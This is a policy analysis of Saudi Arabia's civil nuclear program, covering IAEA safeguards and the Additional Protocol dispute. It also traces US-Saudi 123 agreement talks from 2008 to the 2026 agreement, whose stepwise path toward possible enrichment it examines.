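American officials wanted a change before the protocol had even taken effect. In August 2008 they told Mohamed Al-Suwaiyel, who headed the King Abdulaziz City for Science and Technology, a state research institution, that they wanted Saudi Arabia to revise it. Al-Suwaiyel responded that the kingdom was tracking all 8,000 of its sources of radioactive material, according to a leaked cable, the U.S. Embassy Riyadh's *KACST President on Nuclear Energy and Nonproliferation Developments in Saudi Arabia* (2008). That was beside the point, since the Americans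 were asking about IAEA inspections. (The cable also says that the Saudi cabinet had approved an "additional protocol" signed in 2005. The only protocol Saudi Arabia signed that year was the one exempting it from inspections.)

The Argentine company Invap later built the kingdom's first research reactor at Al-Suwaiyel's institution. By September 2020 the reactor was nearly complete, and Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, was pressing the 31 countries that still had the original small quantities protocol (SQP) to amend it or give it up. "In 2020, the old standard SQP is simply not adequate," he told the board. The agency was discussing this with Riyadh, and Grossi said the talks also covered the Additional Protocol, according to the Arms Control Association's *Saudi Arabia, IAEA Discuss Safeguards* (2020).

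Riyadh took three more years to agree to give up the exemption. In a written statement to the IAEA's annual conference on September 25, 2023, Prince Abdulaziz, the energy minister, announced that the kingdom would rescind the protocol and "implement the full Comprehensive Safeguards Agreement." He told the next year's conference that Saudi Arabia had formally requested the change in July 2024 and wanted it to take effect by the end of December, as VOA (2024) reported.

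Press accounts differ on what happened next. Murphy (2026) wrote in *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections* that Riyadh had "recently signed up to" a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Grossi may have encouraged this reading. He said after the 2023 announcement that once Saudi Arabia had a reactor, "we will have to have a comprehensive safeguards agreement in place" (Zawya, *IAEA chief says Saudi research reactor almost complete*).

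Saudi Arabia and the IAEA rescinded the protocol through an exchange of letters that took effect on December 31, 2024, according to the IAEA's *Agreement between the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia and the International Atomic Energy* (2024). The suspended part of Saudi Arabia's existing safeguards agreement then began to apply. The two sides did not conclude a new agreement, and the IAEA's *Country Factsheets* (2026) still list only the one that Saudi Arabia signed in 2005 and brought into force in January 2009.

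The Washington Institute's *Saudi Arabia Signals It Will Accept Stricter Nuclear Inspections* called the 2023 announcement "effectively a concession" in the kingdom's bargaining over relations with Israel. If so, Saudi Arabia gave up little. It did accept real inspections of its declared material, which it had avoided for almost twenty years, but by about that time it had no other way to use its nearly finished reactor. Invap had the fuel ready to ship, and loading it would have ended the protocol and the Saudi exemption with it. The revised protocol would have offered little more, because it too is meant for countries without a working reactor.

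### The 2020 reports of undeclared sites

The most serious public allegations about the Saudi program date from the years when the IAEA had almost no inspection rights there. On August 4, 2020, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that, according to unnamed Western officials, Saudi Arabia had built a plant with Chinese help to process uranium ore into yellowcake. A letter from the Office of Representative Castro cites the article. Saudi authorities denied the allegation. Other press reports that year described a second possible undeclared site, near al-Uyaynah, northwest of Riyadh. The Congressional Research Service mentions both sets of reports but records a Saudi denial only for the first.

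Nobody has shown that Saudi Arabia violated the NPT or its safeguards agreement at either site. A yellowcake plant would not in itself have violated the treaty.

It is less clear whether Saudi Arabia would have had to declare such a plant. The Congressional Research Service says the safeguards agreement required it to, but Article 32 exempts material in "mining or ore processing activities," with or without the small quantities protocol. The agreement's full procedures begin only when uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched. An ordinary ore mill's product would not be that pure, so the agreement's wording probably allowed Riyadh to build such a mill without telling the IAEA, as long as it reported any relevant imports and exports.

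The lack of a proven violation is also weak evidence that there was no undeclared activity. Until the end of 2024 the IAEA could not verify even declared Saudi material, and it still has little power to look for undeclared activity. For 2024 it concluded only that declared material had stayed in peaceful use in 31 countries with a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol, presumably including Saudi Arabia. The IAEA reserves its broader conclusion, that *all* nuclear material in a country is in peaceful use, for countries with the protocol. Because the protocol also covers uranium mills and undeclared sites, it is the condition that would have helped most to clear the kingdom of the allegations, if they were false.

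### Why Saudi Arabia refused the Additional Protocol

According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), most countries have an Additional Protocol in force, and Guinea and Somalia joined them in 2026. In *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Would Set a Dangerous New Proliferation Precedent*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, Dumbacher asks why Saudi Arabia should not have one in force too.

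Saudi officials do not appear to have answered that question in public. They have often defended enrichment, citing uranium deposits and fuel exports, but have offered no comparable case against the protocol. In the statements quoted from 2023 and 2024, Prince Abdulaziz promised to apply the full safeguards agreement and did not mention the protocol. The closest thing to a stated reason comes from the Trump administration, which wrote in a report to Congress that Saudi "sovereignty concerns" informed the kingdom's position on the protocol, according to a letter from lawmakers that the Office of Senator Markey published. The letter doesn't quote any explanation of those concerns.

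Concern about sovereignty alone does not explain Saudi Arabia's refusal to accept the protocol. A government might well be uneasy about letting inspectors ask to visit undeclared places, possibly including military bases, but the UAE and most of Saudi Arabia's other Gulf neighbors have accepted the protocol.

Another possible reason is equal treatment. Riyadh did give this reason in 2005, when it refused inspections that other countries with small quantities protocols could avoid. That argument is much harder to make about the Additional Protocol, which most countries have. A Saudi official could instead point to Israel and Iran. Israel is outside the NPT and allows the IAEA to inspect only particular items. Iran applied the Additional Protocol from 2016 to 2021 and then stopped (Murphy, 2026, *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers, Grossi says*). But Saudi Arabia was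 also refusing the protocol while Iran applied it, so Iran's example can't have been the original reason.

Saudi Arabia may also have been saving the protocol as a concession. Washington wanted it as part of a nuclear agreement, so if Saudi Arabia had signed it separately with the IAEA, it would have given up that concession and received nothing in return. This would fit Grossi's remark in 2020 that the two sides were discussing the protocol, and the 2008 memorandum, in which Saudi Arabia praised the protocol without adopting it. If so, the kingdom never had to make the concession, because the United States signed the nuclear agreement in 2026 without it.

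The last explanation is that Saudi Arabia wants to keep open the option of building nuclear weapons. A government that wanted to be able to start a secret program would have good reason to refuse inspectors access to undeclared sites. The Arms Control Association writes that Riyadh's reluctance to negotiate a protocol contributed to concerns about its intentions.

The substitute that Saudi Arabia accepted in 2026 allows closer inspection of sensitive work done with the United States but does not open the rest of the country in the same way. That suggests Riyadh objected less to how intrusive inspections were than to how much of the country they could cover. Two of these reasons, the hedge and a concern to protect military secrets, would explain that preference, and the evidence does not distinguish between them. It would be a mistake to treat the refusal by itself as a sign of a weapons program.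 Argentina and Brazil also lack the protocol, though Saudi Arabia has no regional inspection system like theirs.

### Section 1264 and the Rubio-Markey bill

Congress wrote a preference for the Additional Protocol into law in December 2019, while the US-Saudi talks were deadlocked. Section 1264 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2020 bars the president from submitting a Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statement for a 123 agreement if the partner has no Additional Protocol. Every 123 agreement needs this statement, in which the executive branch explains how the agreement meets the nine requirements of section 123. Congress can't begin its formal review without it.

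The president can lift the bar by sending Congress the report on national security and proliferation described earlier and waiting 90 days. The president can then go ahead without Congress's approval, so the protocol is only the default for new partners. The Trump administration took this route in November 2025.

Section 1264 probably gave American negotiators only a little more leverage. Before it passed, they could present the protocol as US policy, and afterward they could add that the law favored it. But any Saudi lawyer who read the section would have seen that the president could drop the condition without asking Congress, so it was a poor way to convince the Saudis that the US could not compromise. The section also does not address enrichment.

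Congress was firmer about financing through the Export-Import Bank, a US government lender that helps foreign customers buy American goods. From fiscal 2020 to fiscal 2025, it restricted the use of the bank's funds to support nuclear exports to Saudi Arabia unless the kingdom accepted both conditions. This made a sale harder to finance but did not forbid one, and Saudi Arabia could have paid in other ways.

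The No Nuclear Weapons for Saudi Arabia Act, a bill from Marco Rubio, then a Republican senator, and the Democrat Ed Markey, would have done more. ExchangeMonitor's *Bipartisan Bill Would Allow Congress to Easily Block Nuclear Tech Sales* (2018) reported that they introduced it in December 2018, with a matching bill in the House. Both chambers would have had to approve a Saudi agreement, so a bare majority in either one could have stopped it. Under existing law, opponents in practice need enough votes to override a veto.

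The letter from Castro's office describes later legislation as requiring any Saudi agreement to meet the gold standard. The current version, the U.S. Congress' *No Nuclear Weapons for Saudi Arabia Act of 2026* (2026), is looser. Both conditions appear in a "sense of Congress," a nonbinding statement of opinion that the United States should not approve an agreement until Saudi Arabia has renounced enrichment and reprocessing and agreed to an Additional Protocol. The vote of approval would have given that opinion force, since members who held it could have rejected an agreement that lacked either condition.

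Markey and Rubio tried again in February 2019, but that bill did not become law either. Markey reintroduced it with Jeff Merkley in March 2026, according to the Office of Senator Merkley's *Senators Markey, Merkley Reintroduce Legislation to Restrict Saudi Access to Nuclear Weapons* (2026). Rubio was by then secretary of state, and his administration had already told Congress it would not insist on the protocol.

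## 2020 to 2025: nuclear cooperation tied to Israel and a defense pact

In 2020 the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Morocco agreed to open diplomatic relations with Israel under the American-brokered Abraham Accords. The first Trump administration rewarded them, promising the UAE F-35 fighter jets and Reaper drones and breaking with most of the world to recognize Morocco's claim to Western Sahara. In *Implications of a Security Pact with Saudi Arabia*, a brief for the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favors military restraint, Pillar (2024) argues that these rewards motivated the Arab governments at least as much as anything they hoped to get from Israel.

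Saudi Arabia did not join the Abraham Accords. President Biden wanted to bring it in, and as the most powerful Arab state and the guardian of Islam's holiest sites, the kingdom could expect more in return than its neighbors had received. Until then, Riyadh had little to offer for a nuclear agreement except reactor purchases. Now it could also offer to normalize relations with Israel, which Washington wanted much more.

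### The Saudi terms

In October 2022 a "very senior Saudi official" told visitors from the Washington Institute that normalization of relations with Israel could come faster if the United States took three steps. *Inside Saudi Arabia* (Satloff and Schenker, 2022) lists them as an affirmation, endorsed by Congress, of the US-Saudi alliance; arms deliveries as dependable as those to a NATO country; and an agreement letting the kingdom exploit its uranium for a "restricted civil nuclear program."

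The offer drew wide attention in March 2023. According to a New York Times report that Deccan Herald republished, Riyadh wanted security guarantees, help with a civil nuclear program and fewer restrictions on arms sales. People familiar with the talks expected any guarantee to be much weaker than the one that binds NATO members.

By May the requests looked larger. In *Saudi Normalization with Israel, Domestic ‘Transformation,’ and U.S. Policy*, Satloff (2023) described a Saudi request for a defense commitment close to NATO's Article 5, under which members treat an attack on one as an attack on all. The nuclear partnership would include uranium mining through to fuel cycle facilities on Saudi territory, and he no longer called the program restricted. Either the Saudis had increased their demands as American interest became clear, or Satloff had learned more about what they wanted from the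 start.

Some observers doubted the offer was serious. Abdulaziz Alghashian, a Saudi researcher, told the Times it might be a rhetorical move to put Biden in the awkward position of refusing something Israel badly wanted. He said Saudi leaders did not want Biden to get the credit for normalization, but "they don't mind Biden taking the blame for its absence." Satloff took the offer more seriously but thought normalization ranked fairly low among Saudi priorities. The crown prince was already considering whether to permit alcohol and non-Muslim worship, and there was a limit to how many controversial changes he could make at once. Riyadh could also wait because it already had quiet cooperation with Israel, including shared intelligence and Israeli spyware.

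### What each government wanted

Satloff set out the bargain as a three-way exchange. With the details that emerged over the following year, it looked roughly like this:

| Government | What it wanted | What it would probably have to give |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | A US defense commitment, easier arms purchases, and nuclear cooperation that included enrichment | Relations with Israel, and limits on technological and military cooperation with China |
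| Israel | Saudi recognition, which other Muslim countries might follow | Restraint on West Bank settlements and annexation, and acceptance of some Saudi enrichment |
| United States | A historic Saudi-Israeli agreement, and a Saudi Arabia less close to China | The defense commitment, the weapons and the nuclear agreement |

Most of the burden fell on the United States, although the central act was a favor to Israel. Saab (2023), in *Why Washington should say no to Riyadh*, called it odd that Saudi Arabia wanted American protection in return for helping an American partner. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, objected that the US relationship with Saudi Arabia "should not run through Israel." He wanted any new arms sales to secure better Saudi behavior toward the United States as well.

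### Why the package raised the price on enrichment

The Obama and first Trump administrations had weighed Saudi enrichment against the benefits of a nuclear agreement alone, mainly reactor sales and some influence over the Saudi program. Neither thought these benefits justified dropping the enrichment condition altogether. Under Biden, refusing to allow enrichment could also mean losing a Saudi-Israeli agreement. The nuclear agreement had become part of what the United States was offering in return for that deal, which made it harder for Washington to set the nuclear terms.

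The package also softened the opposition. Thomas Countryman, a former assistant secretary of state who had held talks with the Saudis, recalled at a July 2024 Quincy Institute panel that the Israelis had repeatedly urged Washington during his time in office not to allow the Saudis any enrichment (*Will Biden's Saudi Security Pact Spark a Nuclear Arms Race?*, 2024). But by 2023, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu was prepared to compromise. *Saudi Push for Enrichment Raises Concerns* (Davenport, 2023) suggests that Riyadh may have put the nuclear agreement into the package partly to win Israel's support. Israeli approval would also help in Congress, and Countryman suspected that the administration was counting on it to carry both the nuclear agreement and the defense commitment through without much criticism.

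Biden could have offered Saudi Arabia a defense guarantee in exchange for a promise not to enrich. The kingdom badly wanted a guarantee, and the United States has long discouraged South Korea from building nuclear weapons by protecting it. But Biden was eager for an agreement before the 2024 election, while the crown prince was in no hurry and, as Pillar points out, could trade recognition of Israel only once. This difference in urgency probably strengthened the Saudi position more than tying the issues together did.

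Some Israelis thought their government had the wrong priorities. In *Normalization for Proliferation?*, published by Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), Guzansky (2023) argued that preventing nuclear proliferation had to come before better relations with Riyadh. In August 2023, Israeli opposition leader Yair Lapid said the kingdom must not have any enrichment.

### September 2023

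The extent of the shift in the US position became public in September 2023, when the Wall Street Journal reported that Israeli officials were quietly working with the Biden administration on a proposal for an American-run enrichment operation in Saudi Arabia (excerpted in the Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News*, 2023). The idea was at an early stage and Biden had not approved it, according to Middle East Eye's *Saudi Arabia could enrich uranium in possible Israel normalisation deal*. Riyadh preferred its own program but was open to an American-run plant.

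The crown prince's Fox News interview aired on September 20. He denied that the talks had stopped and said that "every day, we get closer." Weissert (2023), in *Saudi crown prince comments on relationship with Israel in rare interview*, reported that he called the Palestinian issue very important and hoped for a result that would "ease the life of the Palestinians." That was much less than the Palestinian state that Saudi officials formally demanded. He also repeated his pledge to match an Iranian bomb, which was awkward because Saudi Arabia was asking for an enrichment plant at the time.

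The next day 27 nuclear and Middle East experts urged Biden to refuse. Their letter, published by FDD as *Letter on Kingdom of Saudi Arabia’s request for uranium enrichment* (2023), supported normalization but opposed Saudi enrichment, whether or not it was part of a normalization deal. According to Axios' *Top nuclear experts urge Biden to not allow Saudi uranium enrichment* (2023), the signatories included two former deputy heads of the IAEA and Netanyahu's former national security adviser. They argued that even a plant run by Americans would pose "an unacceptable proliferation risk," and that Washington should not give way out of fear that Riyadh might turn to China. Meanwhile, a senior US official told reporters that the American and Israeli governments fully agreed on their red lines, but neither government published them.

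### The Gaza war and the Saudi condition

On October 7, 2023, Hamas, the Palestinian group that governed Gaza, attacked Israel, and Israel began a devastating war there. Normalization talks paused.

Before the war, Satloff had seen little sign that Riyadh would hold out for a breakthrough on Palestinian statehood. Once the war began, its public position hardened. In January 2024 the foreign minister ruled out relations with Israel without a path to a Palestinian state, Lidman and Shurafa (2024) reported in *Saudi Arabia won’t normalize relations with Israel absent path to Palestinian state*. On February 7, after a White House spokesman had commented on the talks, the Saudi Ministry of Foreign Affairs set stiffer terms in *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs states the discussions* (2024). It ruled out relations until an independent Palestinian state was recognized on the 1967 borders, with East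 Jerusalem as its capital, and Israel had ended its offensive and withdrawn all its forces from Gaza.

In negotiations, the Saudis seem to have asked for less. Pillar cites a summary of talks in May 2024 between the crown prince and Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, in which Saudi Arabia expected only a "credible pathway" toward two states. Pillar thought the crown prince would be comfortable with a vague formula. But Netanyahu rejected a Palestinian state outright, so even that was hard for his government to accept.

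Saudi public opinion also made a retreat riskier. Even before the war, 76% of Saudis in a Washington Institute poll viewed the Abraham Accords negatively. INSS (2026) reports that surveys since then show firm public opposition to normalization, as far as opinion can be measured.

### The nearly finished agreements of 2024

The United States and Saudi Arabia continued to make progress on their parts of the package. In April 2024 Secretary of State Antony Blinken said a defense pact was "potentially very close to completion," according to Breaking Defense (2025). Sullivan traveled to Dhahran on May 19 to finalize a deal that covered defense, nuclear energy and future technologies. Chatham House, a London think tank, judged that the Israeli part had meanwhile "fallen flat."

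The fullest public account of the nuclear terms came from Robert Einhorn, a former State Department official at the Brookings Institution, who spoke on the same panel as Countryman. He said the administration had publicly described the deal as almost final, with the key elements agreed. He understood these to include an American-built enrichment plant in the kingdom, though not necessarily soon. The two governments had also apparently agreed that Saudi Arabia would not cooperate with any other country on nuclear energy as long as it cooperated with the United States.

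Einhorn had also heard that Riyadh would accept the Additional Protocol, and perhaps inspections that went beyond it, as part of a deal, especially one that included the plant. This is the best evidence that Saudi Arabia was saving the protocol to offer as a concession, but it is secondhand, and neither government has published the texts. The Congressional Research Service found that the old differences persisted through the Biden years, which is another reason for some caution about how much the two sides had settled.

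### An American plant on Saudi soil

Under the main compromise, only Americans would run a uranium enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia, and no Saudi would be allowed inside, so Saudis would not learn how to enrich uranium. Einhorn called this a "black box." The Biden administration refused to transfer the technology, and Einhorn expected the administration to insist on inspections partly modeled on those in the 2015 Iran deal.

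The obvious danger was that a future Saudi government would seize the plant and use it to make bomb material. Ariel Petrovics, a fellow at the Quincy Institute, warned on the panel that if the kingdom expelled the Americans, the United States would have handed it a working enrichment facility. Officials and analysts discussed several ways to prevent this:

- The United States could make its defense guarantee void if Saudi Arabia took over the plant.
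- It could station American troops at the plant or nearby.
- Engineers could build in a way to shut down the centrifuges remotely.

Making the American guarantee conditional seems the strongest of these, because the kingdom would lose its protector just when a bomb program made it a target. But the threat of losing the guarantee would not deter Saudi leaders if Iran tested a bomb and they no longer trusted the guarantee, which was the case that worried everyone most.

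It was also unclear who would build and run an enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia. Davenport notes that the United States had only one American-owned enrichment plant, which the company Centrus had begun operating in October 2023. The other commercial plant in the United States belonged to Urenco, a European consortium.

Riyadh's reported openness to a black box is weak evidence against the view that it wanted enrichment only for a bomb. A plant that Saudi engineers never entered could still provide enriched uranium to sell, or prestige, but it would be of little use to a government trying to learn enrichment for a weapons program, unless that government expected to take it over. The evidence is weak because Riyadh never had to sign anything.

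### Brookings and the case for waiting

In a 2024 paper for Brookings, Einhorn proposed postponing the decision through a moratorium of perhaps ten years on enrichment and reprocessing in Saudi Arabia. During that time the kingdom would not pursue either activity, alone or with another country's help, and the two governments would keep the question under review. They would then jointly decide whether to renew the moratorium or lift it.

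In the meantime, under Einhorn's proposal, American companies would lead the first phase of reactor construction. The United States could help build a conversion plant, which turns processed ore into uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use. Saudi Arabia could sell that gas abroad and buy a stake in an enrichment company in the United States, which needed investment to replace Russian supplies. In return, Einhorn wanted Riyadh to accept the Additional Protocol, give up reprocessing, send its spent fuel abroad and hold no more of the gas than it needed.

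The plan resembles the temporary limit in Rick Perry's 2019 letter, but it partly answers the objection that Washington would have lost its leverage by the time the limit expired. Lifting the moratorium would require American consent, so the kingdom could not just wait for it to end. Davenport points out that the United States had similarly put off a South Korean request to reprocess spent fuel. Riyadh might still have broken the moratorium once it had its reactors, but doing so would have violated an agreement.

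Einhorn argued for compromise because he thought that if Washington insisted on the gold standard, Saudi Arabia would refuse, as it always had, and buy from suppliers that demanded less. The United States would then lose both the restrictions it wanted and its view into the Saudi program. His prediction that Riyadh would refuse is well supported. His prediction that it would buy elsewhere is more doubtful, because it had invited bids from four other countries in 2017 and seven years later had not bought a power reactor from any of them. Countryman said the Saudis most wanted American reactors. If so, Washington had more bargaining power than Einhorn's argument implies, though using it might have meant many more years without an agreement.

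Einhorn worried more about the precedent a Saudi enrichment plant would set for other countries than about a Saudi bomb. He had helped refuse South Korea's repeated requests for advance consent to enrichment, and he asked how the United States could keep refusing an ally after agreeing to Saudi enrichment. Russia and China might also start offering enrichment plants, with fewer restrictions, to win reactor contracts. A moratorium would delay the precedent, but Einhorn did not expect the administration to adopt it.

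### The Quincy Institute's case against the package

Pillar objected to the whole bargain. He argued that formal relations between Saudi Arabia and Israel would add little for the United States, because the two countries were not at war and already cooperated on security. He also argued that formal relations would make Israel less likely to settle its conflict with the Palestinians. An American guarantee might also encourage the crown prince to take more risks. Under his leadership, the kingdom had fought a destructive war in Yemen and blockaded Qatar without one.

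Pillar's main fear about the nuclear terms was a race with Iran. If either country seemed to be getting close to a weapon, the other would try to get close too. He argued that helping the Saudis enrich would move them closer to a bomb, whereas the 2015 Iran deal had moved Iran further from one. He also doubted that the package would loosen Saudi ties with China, because China was the kingdom's largest trading partner and the biggest buyer of its oil.

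Einhorn and Pillar disagreed most about the effects of American protection. Einhorn expected a guarantee to reduce Saudi leaders' interest in a bomb and to give Washington a strong reason to stop them from building one. Pillar pointed to September 2019, when an attack that was probably Iranian hit Saudi oil facilities. The United States did not strike back, and the Saudis went on to negotiate with Iran, restoring relations in March 2023. He concluded that rivals settle their differences more readily when Washington stays out. This is only one case, and Saudi Arabia had other reasons to want calm, including its economic plans. Restoring relations also did not remove the nuclear problem, since Saudi leaders kept talking about matching an Iranian bomb.

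### Why Biden could not finish

By mid-2024 the main obstacle seems to have been Saudi normalization with Israel rather than the nuclear terms. Riyadh would not recognize Israel without a path to a Palestinian state, Netanyahu would not provide one, and Biden was reluctant to send Congress a nuclear agreement without normalization. Tying the agreement to normalization had made Washington more generous on enrichment, but it now kept Washington from concluding any deal.

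Einhorn had seen a reasonable case for signing the nuclear agreement alone, since it depended less on the war than the other parts of the deal did. But he doubted that Biden would do it. Time was also short, because the next Congress would have to start the review again if the current one didn't finish before the end of 2024. Biden left office in January 2025 without a nuclear agreement, a defense treaty or Saudi recognition of Israel.

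Satloff had warned Riyadh in 2023 against waiting for a Republican president. He argued that a Democrat's endorsement would give the new partnership broader support, and that the kingdom could lose the deal by delaying. His advice was sound for a treaty, which needs votes from both parties in the Senate, but waiting worked fairly well for most of the other things Saudi Arabia wanted.

### 2025: the package comes apart

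In May 2025, shortly before President Trump traveled to Riyadh, Reuters reported that the United States no longer required Saudi Arabia to normalize relations with Israel before the nuclear talks could progress. The report relied on two unnamed sources, but both governments then acted as if it were true. The talks continued even though Saudi Arabia did not recognize Israel, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the visit presented a Saudi commitment to invest $600 billion in the United States.

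The defense treaty had become less likely too. Israeli strikes had badly weakened Iran and its allies, which made the Saudis less interested in a treaty. Two Gulf sources quoted in Dawn's *Before talks with Trump, Riyadh doubles down on terms for Israel ties* said that a treaty would probably also require the kingdom to curb its growing economic and technology ties with China. But in September Israel tried to kill Hamas leaders in Qatar, another close American partner. F. Gregory Gause, a professor of international affairs at Texas A&M University, said in Dawn's *Saudi recognition of Israel hinges on Palestinian statehood, Washington analysts say* that the Saudis worried about how reliable the United States was. They still wanted a closer defense relationship, and were probably more willing to accept one that Trump could provide by himself.

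The crown prince came to Washington on November 18, his first visit in seven years. Set beside the talks under Biden, the results were as follows:

| Subject | Under discussion with Biden | Result in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | A binding guarantee, ideally in a treaty | The Strategic Defense Agreement, and status as a major non-NATO ally |
| Weapons | Fewer restrictions on sales | Approval of future F-35 deliveries, and an agreement to buy nearly 300 tanks |
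| Nuclear energy | A 123 agreement, reportedly with an American-run enrichment plant | A joint declaration that negotiations were complete |
| Technology | Cooperation on future technologies | A memorandum of understanding on AI |
| Israel | Saudi recognition | No recognition |

That same month, the Commerce Department approved sales of advanced chips to Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company. According to a second White House *Fact Sheet* (2025), the AI memorandum gives the kingdom access to leading American systems while protecting US technology from foreign influence.

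### A defense agreement without a treaty

Saudi Arabia originally sought a treaty that would have committed the United States to defend the kingdom. It would have needed approval from two-thirds of the Senate and been politically hard for a later president to abandon. Trump instead signed the Strategic Defense Agreement as an executive agreement, without a Senate vote, which a successor could drop much more easily.

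The defense agreement's published terms are also weaker. The White House says it eases access for American defense companies, has Saudi Arabia pay toward US costs and strengthens deterrence in the region. Arab News' *The full list of Saudi-US deals clinched in Washington* adds joint training and technology transfers. Neither summary mentions a promise to fight for Saudi Arabia, and Al-Monitor (2025) wrote that the agreement appeared to fall short of the NATO-style treaty Riyadh first wanted.

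Major non-NATO ally status gives a country easier access to American military equipment, research and training, but no promise of defense. It still mattered to the Saudis. Satloff and Schenker remarked in 2022 that the kingdom's absence from the long list of such allies must rankle. Shavit and Guzansky (2025), in *The Washington–Riyadh Axis*, saw the designation as central to the visit and as part of an American effort to keep Riyadh out of rival camps and lead it gradually toward normalization.

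### What Saudi Arabia gave

In return, Riyadh raised its investment pledge to almost $1 trillion. Saudi Arabia's GDP was a little over $1 trillion in 2022, so investing that much would take many years, if it ever happens. Riyadh also agreed to contribute to US defense costs, affirmed that the United States was its primary strategic partner, signed a framework on critical minerals and accepted cars built to American safety standards. American companies became its "partners of choice" for nuclear energy, which sounds weaker than the exclusive arrangement Einhorn had described the year before.

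Saudi Arabia did not recognize Israel. Chatham House's *The crown prince's meeting with Trump has an ambitious agenda* (2025) had predicted this the day before the crown prince's visit, because Riyadh first wanted clear momentum toward a Palestinian state. The crown prince told Trump, "We want to be part of the Abraham Accords," but said he also wanted a clearly defined path to a two-state solution, according to IntelliNews' *US–Saudi strategic pact formalised as Trump backs F-35 sale to the kingdom* (2025). The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, said many of the incentives from the three-way bargain had been "quietly repackaged as US-Saudi achievements." Riyadh could still offer recognition in exchange for something else, and Trump demanded it again in July 2026.

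Biden's negotiators had considered allowing Saudi enrichment as one concession in exchange for a Saudi-Israeli agreement. When Trump separated the issues, he could have returned to the older American position, since Washington was no longer offering the nuclear agreement in exchange for Saudi recognition of Israel. He did not, and the agreement signed in 2026 leaves open a possible path to joint enrichment. Reactor sales and Saudi investment may have been enough reason for him to accept this. But Biden had already shown Riyadh that the American position on enrichment could change, which would have made it hard for any successor to present the gold standard as fixed.

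### The nuclear declaration

After the November 18 declaration, both governments still had to complete domestic legal procedures before they could sign a 123 agreement and bring it into force, according to Saudi Gazette's *Civil nuclear deal paves way for US reactor technology transfer* (2025). Energy Connects' *US Reaches Initial Deal With Saudi Arabia on Nuclear Sharing* reported that neither the White House nor the Energy Department immediately answered when Bloomberg asked whether the deal would include the gold standard. Henry Sokolski, a nonproliferation expert who had helped organize the 2023 letter, thought the two governments would have explained how the agreement dealt with enrichment if they had finished it.

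In the U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S. Energy Secretary and Saudi Arabia's Energy Minister Announce Deal* (2025), Energy Secretary Chris Wright gave one clue about inspections when he spoke of "bilateral safeguard agreements" and did not mention the Additional Protocol. That same month, the administration sent Congress the section 1264 report that let it proceed without the protocol.

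## The 2026 agreement: what it says on enrichment and inspections

The section 1264 report was the first official document to show that the Trump administration had dropped both American conditions. The administration sent it to Congress around November 24, 2025, but did not publish it. The Arms Control Association obtained a copy and described it in February 2026. Reuters also reviewed a copy, according to ThePrint. On November 19, before the report went to Congress, Energy Secretary Chris Wright had told Fox News that there was "no enrichment" in the deal, though the Arms Control Association notes that he may have meant only the joint declaration.

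The law calls for such a report only when a partner lacks the Additional Protocol, so the report's existence showed that inspections in Saudi Arabia would proceed without it. The report was less direct about enrichment. The administration wrote that a bilateral safeguards agreement would cover "the most proliferation sensitive areas of potential nuclear cooperation," listing enrichment, conversion, fuel fabrication and reprocessing. Including enrichment suggests that Saudi Arabia was not giving it up, since inspection rules for it would otherwise have little purpose. The Arms Control Association noted one other possibility, that the enrichment would take place in the United States with Saudi investment.

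The administration gave mostly strategic and commercial reasons. It said American reactor exports would bring influence in the countries that bought them and keep strategic competitors out, and that a reliable Saudi power grid would help the US bases in the kingdom. It also claimed that the agreement would "significantly reduce" the risk of proliferation because American involvement would make the Saudi program more transparent. It did not compare the new inspections with the Additional Protocol or explain what Washington would do if Riyadh misused American technology. It did make one firm commitment, according to *U.S.-Saudi Deal Said to Loosen Nonproliferation Vows* (Davenport, 2026): no nuclear material, equipment or components would go to Saudi Arabia under the agreement until the bilateral safeguards agreement was in force.

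By May 2026 a letter had confirmed that the draft lacked strict guardrails. A State Department spokesperson answered that the draft contained all the terms required by law, according to The Star's *US nuclear power pact with Saudi Arabia lacks strict guardrails, letter says* (2026). That answer was fair but did not address the critics' complaint, because the law requires neither of the conditions they wanted.

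### The steps toward enrichment

President Trump approved the agreement on July 16 (Office of the Federal Register, *Presidential Determination on the Proposed Agreement for Cooperation*, 2026). Wright signed it on July 20 and Prince Abdulaziz on July 22. On August 24 the administration sent Congress the text, now House Document 119-191, along with the bilateral safeguards agreement and an unclassified proliferation assessment.

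As the Arms Control Association quotes and summarizes the text, enrichment in Saudi Arabia under the agreement would take several steps:

1. Once the agreement takes effect, the two governments begin a two-year Joint Enrichment and Conversion Study.
2. During the study they consult on suitable technologies, including ones that American developers might first demonstrate in the United States. They also consider proliferation risks and whether the IAEA could inspect such a plant.
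3. After the study they consult on transferring sensitive facilities or technology, and on the approvals each government would need at home.
4. If both agree in writing, enrichment may go ahead, at first to no more than 5% uranium-235.
5. To go higher, up to 20%, they must complete a second joint study of enrichment at that level.

The United States can refuse at the fourth step, whatever the study finds. Menton reads the text as creating no obligation to supply sensitive technology, and an administration memo described in NPR's *Trump administration signs commercial nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia* makes the same point. The agreement also rules out transfers of restricted data, such as centrifuge designs. It commits Washington to study and discuss Saudi enrichment, so Davenport (2026), in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*, goes too far in writing that the text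 confirms US support for a Saudi decision to develop it.

Still, Riyadh gained something from this procedure. Every 123 agreement gives the United States a veto over the enrichment of material it has supplied, but Menton notes that the agreements don't usually spell out how a partner might get consent. This one sets a timetable for raising the question and names the levels of enrichment under discussion. The wording of the study also somewhat favors the Saudi side. Under a passage quoted by the Arms Control Association, the two governments may look into supporting the "long-term commercial feasibility" of enrichment in both countries, which sounds more like looking for ways to make a plant profitable than testing whether it would be.

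Wright has said there is no reason to bring enrichment to Saudi Arabia in the near term, since the kingdom does not yet have a reactor. Menton finds it hard to imagine the study favoring a plant on commercial or security grounds. This seems right on the economics, since Saudi ore is poor and fuel is available abroad, but the two governments have not publicly said who will carry out the study. If they want a plant for political reasons, they can probably find assumptions under which it makes money.

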